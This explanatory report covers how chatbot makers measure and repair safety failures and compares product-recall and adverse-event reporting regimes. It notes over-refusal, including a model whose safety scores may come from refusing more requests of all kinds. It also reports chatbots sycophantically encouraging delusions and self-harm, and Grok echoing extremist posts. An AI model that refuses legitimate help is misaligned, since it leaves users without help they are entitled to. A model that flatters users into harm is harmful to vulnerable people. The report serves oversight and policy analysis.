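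OpenAI also built the tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies, which can exaggerate improvement. Suppose a model has a random 20% chance of failing each of 1,000 prompts. If a company collects the 200 or so failures and runs the same model on them again, only about 40 will fail, an apparent improvement of 80% without any repair. OpenAI avoided the simplest form of this error by running the August model on the finished tests. But tests built around an old model's habitual weaknesses still favour a newer model with different weaknesses.

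The clinicians' ratings are the strongest evidence because they don't depend on OpenAI's software. They cover more than 1,800 replies and show a smaller improvement, roughly 40% to 50%. They measure it against a different starting point, GPT-4o, so they neither confirm nor refute the 65% to 80% figure. The software's grades show a 61% fall in substandard replies about suicide and self-harm, the smallest of the three improvements, whereas the clinicians found their largest improvement there.

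The update probably improved replies, since all three measurements showed improvement. It also seems to have slightly raised the share of questions that GPT-5 answered with made-up information, from 49% to 52% on a test of short factual questions. None of the measurements covers what happened to users afterwards.

### Results for newer models

OpenAI's more recent tests use simulated users. *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's report on an August 2026 update, gives the share of replies that complied with its safety policies. In deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 81.6%, and a June 2026 version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 96.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that replaced it, scored 90.1%, so the share of replies that broke the policies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%.

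These percentages are per reply, and a conversation contains many replies. If failures were independent, a 20-reply conversation would include at least one failure about 49% of the time at the June rate and 88% at the August rate. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true figures are likely to be lower, but still much higher than the per-reply rates.

OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate why this result differed from the one with simulated users. The simulated users may be unrealistically difficult, or the live measurement may not be sensitive enough to detect a rare failure. In April 2025 OpenAI had also trusted favourable data from real users over a warning from another source. That data came from an A/B test that measured whether users were pleased, whereas the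 live data on GPT-5.6 Sol at least measured bad replies.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models that OpenAI released later that month, showed no statistically significant change from their predecessors, so the improvement may not reach people who use a cheaper model.

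Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved how it handled them.

Transluce, a research organisation, ran the largest independent test. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models dating from May 2024 to July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes still responded poorly in less clear situations, such as role-play and creative writing about suicide. Role-play is a particular concern because some companion sites offer little else. The simulations were more realistic than most outside tests because OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people talk to their chatbots.

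OpenAI's tests for users under 18 also showed progress in August 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8% on conversations about eating disorders, up from 63.5% for the June model. Two months later, Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas and called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The two assessments do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI's scores describe the model's replies, while Common Sense Media assessed the whole product, including the alerts to parents, which can fail to arrive even if the model improves.

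### Character.AI and Grok

In October 2025 Character.AI, a role-play service that several families had sued, announced that it would remove open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by November 25. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and it planned to lower the limit as the date approached. Teenagers could still use the characters for other things, such as making stories and videos.

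This repair can prevent harm that builds up over months of seemingly innocent conversation, because it doesn't rely on software to recognise a dangerous message. But the company has to know who is under 18. Teenagers who pass for adults keep the feature, as do vulnerable adults, and teenagers who lose it may move to a site with weaker safeguards.

xAI's chatbot Grok needed a different kind of repair. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Four days later the company apologised and blamed a change to the code that prepares Grok's input. The change had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok more likely to echo extremist posts by X users. It had also brought back old instructions, including one telling Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct.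 xAI removed the old code and undertook to publish Grok's new hidden instructions.

Because the cause was in the model's input, xAI could correct it without retraining the model. Publishing the instructions lets outsiders check part of the fix. But if xAI's explanation is right, a few lines of text were enough to produce the messages, and another careless edit could do the same. Character.AI's fix is slower and drives users away, but editing a character's instructions can't undo it.

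### Checking that a repair works

Engineers start by replaying the conversation from the incident, along with variations on it. They should keep some variations out of the training data, because a model can learn to handle the examples it has seen without learning to handle similar ones. When OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra resisted attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, half of the test prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training. Similarly, a company could have one group write training conversations modelled on an incident and another group write the test conversations.

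Some tests should begin in the middle of a conversation that has already gone wrong. OpenAI does this in its mental-health tests, which it describes as typically very long conversations containing undesired replies from earlier models. A repaired model may behave well at the start of a chat but go along with a delusion that the previous version encouraged for 50 messages. Real users will continue such chats with the repaired model after an update.

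Anthropic tests how Claude handles suicide and self-harm without claude.ai's hidden instructions, to see the model's own tendencies more clearly. Testing with those instructions shows what claude.ai users will experience. A company that sells access to its model needs both results, because its customers will use different instructions.

The tests must also measure excessive refusal. A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect safety score but would be useless to a nurse asking about overdoses or a widow who wants to talk about her husband's suicide. OpenAI therefore measures both how often a model handles harmful requests safely and how often it helps with legitimate ones, and Astra improved on both. OpenAI cautioned that some of GPT-6 Luna's higher scores for resisting tricks may come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

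Developers need to check ordinary conversations too. When OpenAI added notes about earlier signs of risk to ChatGPT's input, it tested whether this made everyday chats worse and found that users had no meaningful preference. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a public test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that covers emergencies as well as subjects such as everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI included it in the tests for an October 2026 update to its cheaper models (*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026). Because the test is public, other companies and outside researchers can use it, but a developer could also train its model to do well on it.

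Before releasing a model, a company can estimate how it will behave in typical use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took a random sample of past GPT-5.5 conversations whose users had allowed this use of their data. It had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, then used software to look for violations. OpenAI forecast that unacceptable replies about mental health would fall from about 0.03% of all replies to 0.02%, and that prohibited sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. In a check on the method, simulated and actual rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed by a factor of 1.2.

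The forecast covers real conversations, unlike tests that consist only of hard cases. But like any replay that starts late in a conversation, it can't show whether the new model would have led the conversation somewhere worse.

A staged release gives the repaired model to a small share of users first. The company should decide in advance which result would make it halt the release, and should count harmful replies as well as thumbs-up ratings. By the sample-size formula for trials, detecting a rise in harmful replies from 0.03% to 0.06% takes about 78,000 replies from each of the old and repaired models, assuming software labels the replies correctly. ChatGPT could collect that many quickly, while a small companion site might need weeks.

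After the full release, the company has to keep measuring with the same definitions and grading software. Otherwise a change in the grading can look like a change in the chatbot. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its tools keep changing. It could solve much of this problem by saving a sample of old replies and regrading them with each new tool.

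### What companies owe the people affected

Repairing a chatbot protects future users, but people harmed by the old version may not know that it had a fault. OpenAI explained the April 2025 update in public posts, but someone who made a rash decision that weekend with ChatGPT's encouragement might never have read them. Operators can usually tell from their logs who used a faulty version and for how long, so they could notify those users directly. US state attorneys general have since asked chatbot companies to do this. A person with delusions could take a message from the company as confirmation of them, so the notices need careful wording, which clinicians could help with.

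A family that reports a death needs a reply from a person and a copy of the conversation log, including the model version and any safety flags. Without these records, the family can't check the company's account or ask an independent expert to do so. Injured users may also need help finding or paying for treatment. A company can offer this help without accepting blame, much as an airline assists passengers' families before investigators know why the plane crashed. Its lawyers may still advise against sharing the records, since they could support a legal claim.

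Few companies respond publicly in any detail. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Editors had marked 163 news reports and other documents, covering 48 of the incidents, as containing a response. Only five were official statements that the developer or operator had volunteered, and these promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned or would do differently. The others quoted companies answering journalists or regulators, or recorded the reactions of people such as victims and legislators.

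These figures understate how often companies act. The database relies mostly on press coverage, its editors began marking responses only in 2023, and a company may repair a product or settle with a family in private. The study also predates most of the lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, which have since led OpenAI to make more detailed statements. But the study suggests that companies seldom volunteer a useful public account.

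Developers' responses also seemed to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, but it opened an official investigation within a month when another of its AI systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues found no responses from large developers in cases where another business had deployed their language model, as many companion sites do. Large companies gave individual users a substantial response mainly when a regulator had authority over the harm and used it.

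## Product-safety reporting and recall

In the United States, companies that make household goods must tell the government about dangerous products, and the government can order a recall, which is a formal corrective action such as a repair, replacement, refund or withdrawal. When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in April 2025, it decided for itself when to act, whom to tell and whether the fix had worked, whereas recall law takes some of those decisions away from the company.

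### From complaint to correction

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency responsible for most household goods. *Substantial product hazards*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires a company to report to the CPSC when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that may put the public at substantial risk of injury, or is unreasonably likely to kill or seriously injure someone. The company must report even if no one has been hurt, and the CPSC advises businesses, "when in doubt, report."

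Suppose a customer emails the maker of an electric heater to say the heater's plug melted. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the email should ordinarily reach the person responsible for reporting within five working days. If the maker isn't sure that the problem is reportable, it normally has up to ten working days to investigate. Once it has enough information, it must report within 24 hours. A maker that took the full five and ten days would report about three weeks after the email arrived.

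The company gains nothing by investigating badly, because after ten days the CPSC assumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. It also gives up little by reporting, since it can deny in the report that the heater is defective.

A full report includes the number of heaters sold, copies or a summary of the complaints, and a chronology that starts with the first warning. CPSC staff then judge how serious the hazard is, and many reports lead to no further action. If the heater needs correcting, the maker can offer a voluntary plan that explains the cause, if known, and how the maker will warn customers and fix the fault. If the maker refuses, the commission can hold a hearing and order the maker to stop distribution, notify buyers, and repair, replace or refund the heaters. The commission can also ask a court to halt distribution while the case continues.

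After ordering a remedy, the commission must approve the maker's plan for carrying it out, and can amend a plan that isn't working. If the maker doesn't follow the plan, the commission can revoke its approval, and the maker may then no longer distribute the product. The commission must also consider whether a repair changes what the product is meant to do. By that standard, making a chatbot refuse to discuss illness at all would be a poor way to stop it from giving dangerous medical advice.

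Late reporting can be expensive. According to the CPSC, Johnson Health Tech Trading agreed in 2026 to pay a $16.875 million civil penalty for failing to immediately report a fall hazard in its treadmills.

The public may still hear nothing for a long time. The CPSC generally can't disclose a company's report unless the agency has filed a legal complaint, reached a settlement over the product or published a safety finding, or the company consents. The same system for chatbots would have let a regulator learn of a case like Alice Carrier's within weeks of OpenAI doing so, but newspapers might not have learned of it any sooner.

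### Cars, medical devices and EU products

Other product-safety laws use the same basic steps but start their reporting deadlines at different points. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles vehicle defects and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles medical devices. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products where no more specific EU safety law does.

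| Products | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer goods | Information suggesting a rule violation, a hazardous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | 24 hours, after up to ten working days of investigation | CPSC | Repair, replacement or refund; halt to distribution |
| US vehicles | The maker determines that a safety defect exists | Five working days | NHTSA | Free repair, replacement or refund |
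| US medical devices | The device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could if repeated | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed | FDA | Correction or removal |
| EU consumer goods | The maker has reason to believe the product is dangerous, or learns of a serious accident | Immediately, or without undue delay for accidents | National authorities | Usually a choice of at least two from repair, replacement and refund |

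The reporting trigger for medical devices would suit chatbots best, because a maker must report if its device "may have" contributed to a death. Often nobody can say more than that about a chatbot's role in a suicide. A vehicle maker's reporting deadline starts only when it decides that a defect exists, although the law also penalises makers that should have decided sooner.

Car recalls are the nearest precedent for correcting software remotely. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Tesla sent the repair as a remote software update. The following April, the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, after cars that had received it crashed. An update can reach every car without fixing the problem, and NHTSA had the power to check whether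 this one had worked.

### Does a chatbot count?

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the FDA, NHTSA and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already have recall and enforcement powers that apply to AI. These powers do cover AI in a car or an insulin pump, but they are much harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot on a website.

The CPSC can act only on a "consumer product", which the U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines as an "article" that consumers buy or use at home, at school or elsewhere. A free product can qualify. But "article" suggests a physical object, and the definition doesn't mention software. A forum post, *AI-Relevant Regulation*, argues that many AI systems are consumer products and points out that OpenAI and Anthropic list their models under "Product" on their websites. The label is weak evidence that the law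 covers them, since banks also call their accounts products.

The next problem is whether the Act covers the kinds of harm linked to chatbots. It defines a risk of injury as a risk of "death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness", which could cover suicide and arguably psychosis. The agency's acting chairman rejects this broad reading. In *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Feldman (2026) told toy companies that the CPSC is "not a content regulator" and has no authority over mental, emotional or psychological harm. He also excluded physical harm not caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation. That seems to rule out a suicide after months of conversation, and probably the case of the man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide after a chatbot misinformed him.

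A speech doesn't bind a court, and another chairman could read the Act differently, but a change looks unlikely soon. Sidley's *Product Liability Update* (2026) reports that Brien Lorenze, then a nominee to the commission, agreed in June 2026 that its authority depends on physical injury caused by a physical component. The commission had not been able to hold formal votes since President Trump removed several commissioners in 2025. It regained its quorum when Lorenze took office on September 8, 2026, according to CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze, Restoring Commission* (2026).

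The CPSC's response on AI toys shows how narrow this reading is. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys* contains a January 2026 appeal to the CPSC to protect children from chatbots, particularly those in toys. A month later, Feldman replied in effect that the agency would act on physical injuries and had found no evidence that AI in toys had caused any. On his reading, the CPSC could recall a talking bear whose battery burned a child, but not one that encouraged a child to self-harm.

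The FDA generally considers software a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the maker's own claims are important evidence of intent. An app advertised as a treatment for depression is therefore probably a device, while ChatGPT probably is not, even if many people use it as a therapist.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental-health devices based on generative AI, none of which the agency had authorised at the time. The members discussed what evidence and monitoring hypothetical products would need, including a therapy chatbot for adults with depression. Their advice does not bind the FDA, and the meeting was about products with a medical purpose, so it did not bring general chatbots under the device rules.

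Under guidance on wellness products that the FDA revised in January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for low-risk products that promote general health, for example by helping people manage stress. A company that markets a chatbot for stress instead of an anxiety disorder therefore has a good chance of avoiding regulation as a device. It would still have to argue that the chatbot is low-risk, which is debatable if some users tell it they want to die.

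A general chatbot can therefore fall outside both agencies' oversight. The FDA doesn't regulate it because its maker doesn't claim that it treats an illness, and the CPSC doesn't because it doesn't directly cause injuries such as burns or cuts. If the FDA did classify a chatbot as a medical device, the CPSC couldn't regulate it, because the Consumer Product Safety Act excludes medical devices.

The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In a 2021 settlement, it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of deceiving users about their data. To use the same power after a suicide, the FTC would have to show that the chatbot company had misled people about safety or treated them unfairly.

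The EU regulation is more promising. It covers any "item" that consumers are likely to use, including free items and those supplied as part of a service, and its introductory text recognises that digitally connected products can pose risks to mental health. Companies must consider a product's ability to learn and change when they assess its safety. But the regulation doesn't state whether software supplied on its own is an item, so it may not cover a chatbot on a website, though it clearly covers one in a doll.

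### What it would mean to recall a model

In one respect, a hosted chatbot should be easier to recall than almost any physical product. The model runs on computers that the company controls, so the company can switch every user to another version within about a day. It doesn't have to find units in people's houses or take them back, as it would with a recalled heater.

The usual remedies would therefore take different forms for a chatbot. A repair might be a new filter or a retrained model, and a replacement would be a different model. A refund could return a month or two of fees to subscribers, but it would not help people who use the chatbot for free. The operator could warn account holders directly, whereas a heater company may not know who bought its heaters.

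A CPSC recall notice normally includes the model number, the number of units, the dates of manufacture and sale, a description of the hazard, the number of known injuries and deaths, and the victims' ages. A similar notice for a chatbot could give the model version, the dates it was in use, the number of people who used it, and the number of injuries reported. Researchers trying to estimate how often chatbots harm people lack these user numbers. The notice would not show which of the reported injuries the model caused.

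Switching versions doesn't remove everything the faulty model produced. If it told a user that he had discovered a secret code, that reply stays in the conversation, and a note about the "discovery" may stay in memory. The replacement model will then receive both as input. A thorough recall would identify affected accounts, save copies of such notes for investigators, and then correct or delete the originals.

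Recalling a model is harder when other companies have built applications on it. A companion site that pays to use a developer's model may have written its hidden instructions for a particular version. The developer can shut that version down, but the site might then stop working or behave unpredictably with the replacement. Under US recall law, the CPSC can already order a manufacturer to notify all of a product's distributors and tell them to stop distributing it. A developer could notify businesses quickly because it knows which ones pay for access. It would know less about their users, so the sites would have to send their own notices.

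Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own computer, modify it and pass it on. The developer can publish a warning and a corrected version and stop offering the old one, but can't switch off copies people already have. This makes a recall harder than one for physical goods, because people can keep making new copies of the faulty model. A regulator could still act against a commercial site that kept offering the model, if the law treated the site as a distributor.

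### The attorneys general's demands

While federal agencies were declining to treat chatbots as recallable products, state officials asked the companies to recall them voluntarily. In December 2025, the attorneys general of 42 US states and territories, including the District of Columbia, wrote to 13 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI's parent company. They wanted commitments by January 16, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter to A.I* (2025). Eleven of the 13 companies had addresses in California, whose attorney general did not sign.

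The 16 requests in the Attorneys General's (2025) letter included one that companies prepare recall procedures with a record of success and use them if the companies could not stop dangerous sycophantic or delusional outputs. The letter cited a CPSC recall checklist as an example. Two months later, the CPSC's acting chairman said the agency had no authority over psychological harm.

They also asked companies to publish timelines for detecting and responding to harmful outputs, and suggested responding to the most dangerous ones within 24 hours. Companies would keep a public log of incidents and corrections, describe changes to training, and publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy. This would give the public much more information than it gets from the CPSC, which keeps most company reports confidential.

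Companies were also asked to promptly notify anyone who had received a potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional reply. They were asked to have independent auditors examine their models, to let state and federal regulators review the audits, and to let academics test models before release and publish their findings without the company's approval.

The letter's main weakness is its definition of a delusional output, which includes any reply that is false or likely to mislead the user. Chatbots make factual mistakes constantly, so the definition covers many ordinary errors. The letter limits its requests about recalls and user notices to "dangerous" or "potentially harmful" outputs, but it gives no test for either. If a company sends too many notices, users might ignore the important ones.

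The letter doesn't create a power to order recalls. The attorneys general warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be breaking existing state laws on defective products, warnings, unfair practices and children's privacy. To force a company to do anything on the list, a state would have to show in court that one of those laws required it, or reach a settlement.

Some companies have since taken steps that match parts of the list. OpenAI's April 2026 policy explains when the company contacts the police, parents or a trusted contact, which is the kind of published protocol the attorneys general had asked for. OpenAI and Anthropic also supplied data for Transluce's independent tests, but those tests were not audits for regulators. Neither step notifies users who received a harmful reply or commits a company to a recall procedure. Both companies were already publishing safety results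 with new models before the letter, so it did not prompt that practice.

### Should regulators have a recall power?

A recall power would matter most when a company denies that its chatbot is faulty or delays fixing it. The company has most of the evidence, and acting on it may lose the company users or weaken its position in a lawsuit. A regulator with this power could demand the evidence, require a warning to users and check the repair. It could also act before anyone proved that the chatbot caused a particular death, because product-safety law covers risks of harm. One faulty version can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day, so many could be harmed while the regulator waited for that proof.

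A defect is hard to define. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a knife isn't defective just because its sharp blade can injure people, since the blade must be sharp to be useful. But a kite made of electrically conductive material is defective if it can reach power lines, even though the material also makes it beautiful. Regulators weigh a product's usefulness against how severe and obvious the risk is, who is exposed to it and whether misuse is foreseeable.

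A chatbot's willingness to go along with a user has something in common with both the knife and the kite. It is essential for writing fiction, but dangerous when a user believes the fiction is real. If a developer can reduce sycophancy without making the chatbot much less useful, as OpenAI says it has done, the chatbot is more like the kite. A developer that couldn't would have a stronger case for comparing its product to the knife.

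Some safety features are easier to judge. The regulations give the example of a garage fan advertised as switching on when carbon monoxide reaches a dangerous level. If the fan doesn't switch on, it is defective even if nobody knows why, because people rely on it. Similarly, if an alert that a company promises to parents repeatedly failed to arrive in a properly conducted test, a regulator could call the feature defective without settling whether the chatbot had harmed anyone.

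A recall threshold of zero failures would be unworkable for a chatbot's replies. OpenAI forecast that about 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would be unacceptable replies about mental health. At a billion replies a day, that would be 200,000 a day, and the model would be under permanent recall. A regulator would have to set a maximum rate for specific, serious failures, such as encouraging a suicide plan that a user has described, and specify how companies must measure it. It could also require companies to report when a new version does significantly worse than the last.

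Such a rule would be hard to apply to a case like GPT-5.6 Sol, which did worse than its predecessor on self-harm with simulated users but not with real ones. If the CPSC's rules had covered chatbots, OpenAI would have had to evaluate the bad test result, and ten working days might not have been enough to explain why the two results conflicted. Under the principle "When in doubt, report," OpenAI would at least have shown both results to someone outside the company.

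Variation in a chatbot's replies doesn't justify exempting it from recall. Critics can also object that there is no single faulty product to recall, because different users get different replies. But physical defects often appear only under certain conditions too. A battery fault, for example, may start a fire in one phone out of many thousands. The CPSC considers the conditions in which a defect appears as well as how many people it could injure. Variation does make a chatbot's failure rate harder to measure, which is a reason to require better testing.

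Reporting rules can also be too broad. Gailmard and colleagues warn that vague criteria discourage companies from taking part or leave agencies with too many poor reports. They recommend starting with mandatory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for less serious ones. The CPSC counted 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025, a record, and 26 million recalled products. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, so an agency with the CPSC's capacity couldn't examine every complaint about it.

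Suddenly withdrawing a chatbot can also hurt people. Someone who relies on a companion chatbot may feel bereaved when it disappears, and a person in crisis could lose the only place where they talk about it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for subscribers within days. An order to stop distributing GPT-4o would have prevented OpenAI from restoring it, which would have protected the users it was harming but taken it away from those it was helping.

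A regulator would usually have gentler options than immediate withdrawal. It could order a repair and leave the chatbot running with stricter filters in the meantime, or give users notice and let them keep their conversations while the operator moved them to a safer model. Withdrawing the chatbot immediately makes sense when a fault is severe and no filter can contain it. Even then, the operator should first decide where to send users who are in the middle of a conversation about suicide.

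## Adverse-event reporting in medicine and aviation as a model

Before a regulator can order a recall, someone has to notice that a product may be dangerous. Medicine and aviation have reporting systems for this purpose. The medical ones collect reports of adverse events, which are bad outcomes that follow the use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. A doctor who sees one patient develop a strange rash after taking a new drug can't conclude much, but an analyst with 50 such reports from 50 doctors has a reason to investigate. Several groups of researchers have proposed similar systems for AI, and they disagree about what companies should have to report.

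### How the existing systems work

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine whose maker had not tested it for safety. Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before a drug could be sold, and in 1962 it made drug companies report adverse reactions to the FDA, as Gailmard and colleagues recount.

Companies now send these reports to the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System. Doctors and patients may also report, and doctors who do so voluntarily have some protection from civil liability. The FDA publishes the data, so both its own staff and outside researchers can look for patterns. If they find one, the agency can investigate further, warn doctors, have the drug's label changed or seek a recall. In a project called RADAR, which began in 1998, academics followed up individual cases and found side effects of cancer drugs and anticoagulants that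 clinical trials and routine monitoring had missed. Their work led to FDA warnings and new labels.

The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Most reports are voluntary. Analysts compare how often an event appears after a particular vaccine with how often they would expect it. An unusually high count leads to more research and, if necessary, a public notice.

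Aviation's best-known system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), collects reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics about mistakes and hazards, most of which hurt nobody. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates these workers, but it has NASA run the system because NASA can't punish anyone in the industry. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use them for enforcement, so a pilot who admits to a mistake can avoid a licence suspension. NASA's analysts share what they learn through non-binding safety notices.

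Airlines must report serious accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them with the help of flight recorders and recommends changes, but it cannot impose them.

### Where reporting worked and where it failed

ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had recorded, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim. A forum post, *AI Incident Reporting*, credits the system with drastically reducing the US aviation fatality rate. That effect is harder to establish because aircraft, training and cockpit alarms were also improving.

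The Federal Railroad Administration tried to repeat the success of ASRS with a confidential system for reporting railway close calls, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted administrator were evidently not enough. Wei and Heim note that the FAA had involved the aviation industry in designing ASRS from an early stage.

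Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would readily join a voluntary system. The companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Another of the FAA's voluntary programmes works through labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Wei and Heim also worry that a regulator working so closely with AI companies might end up serving the companies' interests.

Reports are of little use unless someone analyses them together. After COVID-19 vaccines were introduced, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. The risk first appeared to be general, but later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the increase was limited to younger men. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that breaking the reports down by demographic group from the start would have confirmed this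 sooner. Analysts could similarly break chatbot reports down by age, model version and whether memory was switched on, since an average over all users can hide a serious risk to a few.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints about banks to those banks, which must respond. This may help the customer who complained. Academics have also found troubling patterns across the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from studying them collectively. A chatbot company could likewise answer every complaint but miss a fault because it never studied the complaints together.

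### Why reports can't give a rate

Doctors and patients report few of the drug reactions they see. In a 2006 review of 37 studies, *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94% went unreported. The middle half of the studies gave figures between 82% and 98%.

It is impossible to calculate how common a reaction is from adverse-event reports alone. If n is the number of reports, r the share of reactions that people report, and E the number of people who took the drug, the rate is n / (r × E). Suppose a million people take a drug and the FDA receives 120 reports of liver damage. If people report 6% of cases, there were 2,000 cases, or one in every 500 patients. But r could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%, so the number of cases could be anywhere from about 670 to 6,000.

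Even this calculation assumes that the drug caused every reported case and that nobody reported the same case twice. It also treats r as constant, although serious reactions, new drugs and news coverage affect how many people report. The reports don't contain E, so the analyst has to get it from sales or prescription records, which show how many people bought the drug but not how many took it.

A legal duty to report can help, but it doesn't guarantee complete data. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that compliance is low even when reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) gives a more encouraging example from road safety. Between 2016 and 2021, the federal vehicle regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021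 it ordered companies to report such crashes, and over the next two years it recorded 522. The order probably accounts for much of the increase, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts investigations and the second counts reports, and more cars had the technology by then.

### Six choices for an AI system

Gailmard and colleagues studied reporting systems in health, transport and digital security and list six things that anyone designing one has to decide.

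| Choice | Question | Example from an existing system |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | What must people report, and what may they report? | Drug reactions that cause death or permanent incapacity |
| Information | What goes in the report, and how do people submit it? | The vaccine, the event and the patient's demographic details |
| Reporters | Who has to report, and who is allowed to? | Drug companies must, doctors and patients may |
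| Timeline | How soon must the report arrive? | 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data, in the EU |
| Sharing | Who sees the report, and what do they use it for? | The public can read ASRS reports with identities removed |
| Penalties and protections | What happens to people who report, or fail to? | Pilots who report mistakes get limited immunity |

On the first choice, they favour starting with a narrow duty to report severe events and leaving the rest to voluntary reports. This makes reports more consistent and gives the agency time to build its staff and procedures. They cite as a precedent Sentinel, the FDA's programme for monitoring medical products, which started with a few types of event and expanded later.

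Under their plan, the main AI developers would be required to report because they understand their systems best, while businesses and members of the public could report voluntarily. Companies that reported promptly and openly would not face punitive enforcement unless they had been wilfully negligent or committed misconduct. Without that protection, a company could appear more dangerous than others because it reported more honestly.

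The California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, also favours a narrow reporting duty combined with voluntary reports. Gailmard and two of her three co-authors contributed to it, so it isn't independent support. Its case rests partly on cost, since companies have to file only when something goes wrong and the agency doesn't have to inspect every product. Reports can also reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. But somebody has to read them, and the California report cites an estimate that running the federal system for reporting cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years.

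The California report also suggests exempting developers from some reporting duties if they test a model sufficiently before release and publish a summary. This would be risky for chatbots. OpenAI's release tests for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, did not cover sycophancy. User reports matter most where a company's tests have gaps, so testing shouldn't excuse a company from collecting and passing on those reports.

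### Where the proposals disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over near misses. In their 2025 proposal for CSET, Dixon and Frase want companies to report near misses as well as actual harm. In their example, a self-driving car runs a stop sign when no other car is at the junction. The fault is the same as it would have been in a crash, and studying it could prevent one. They would make reporting voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event.

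Evidence from medicine supports Wei and Heim's view that near misses contain a great deal of information. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A reporting system limited to severe harm would have missed almost all of these incidents.

Dixon and Frase's definition includes harm that someone or something intercepted, so it could cover every dangerous chatbot reply that a filter blocked, far too many for an agency to read. A company could instead report the total number of these replies for each model version, along with a small sample for investigators to examine. The totals would show any sudden rise after an update.

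Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal closer to Gailmard's. Companies would have to report deaths and other grave events but could choose whether to report near misses.

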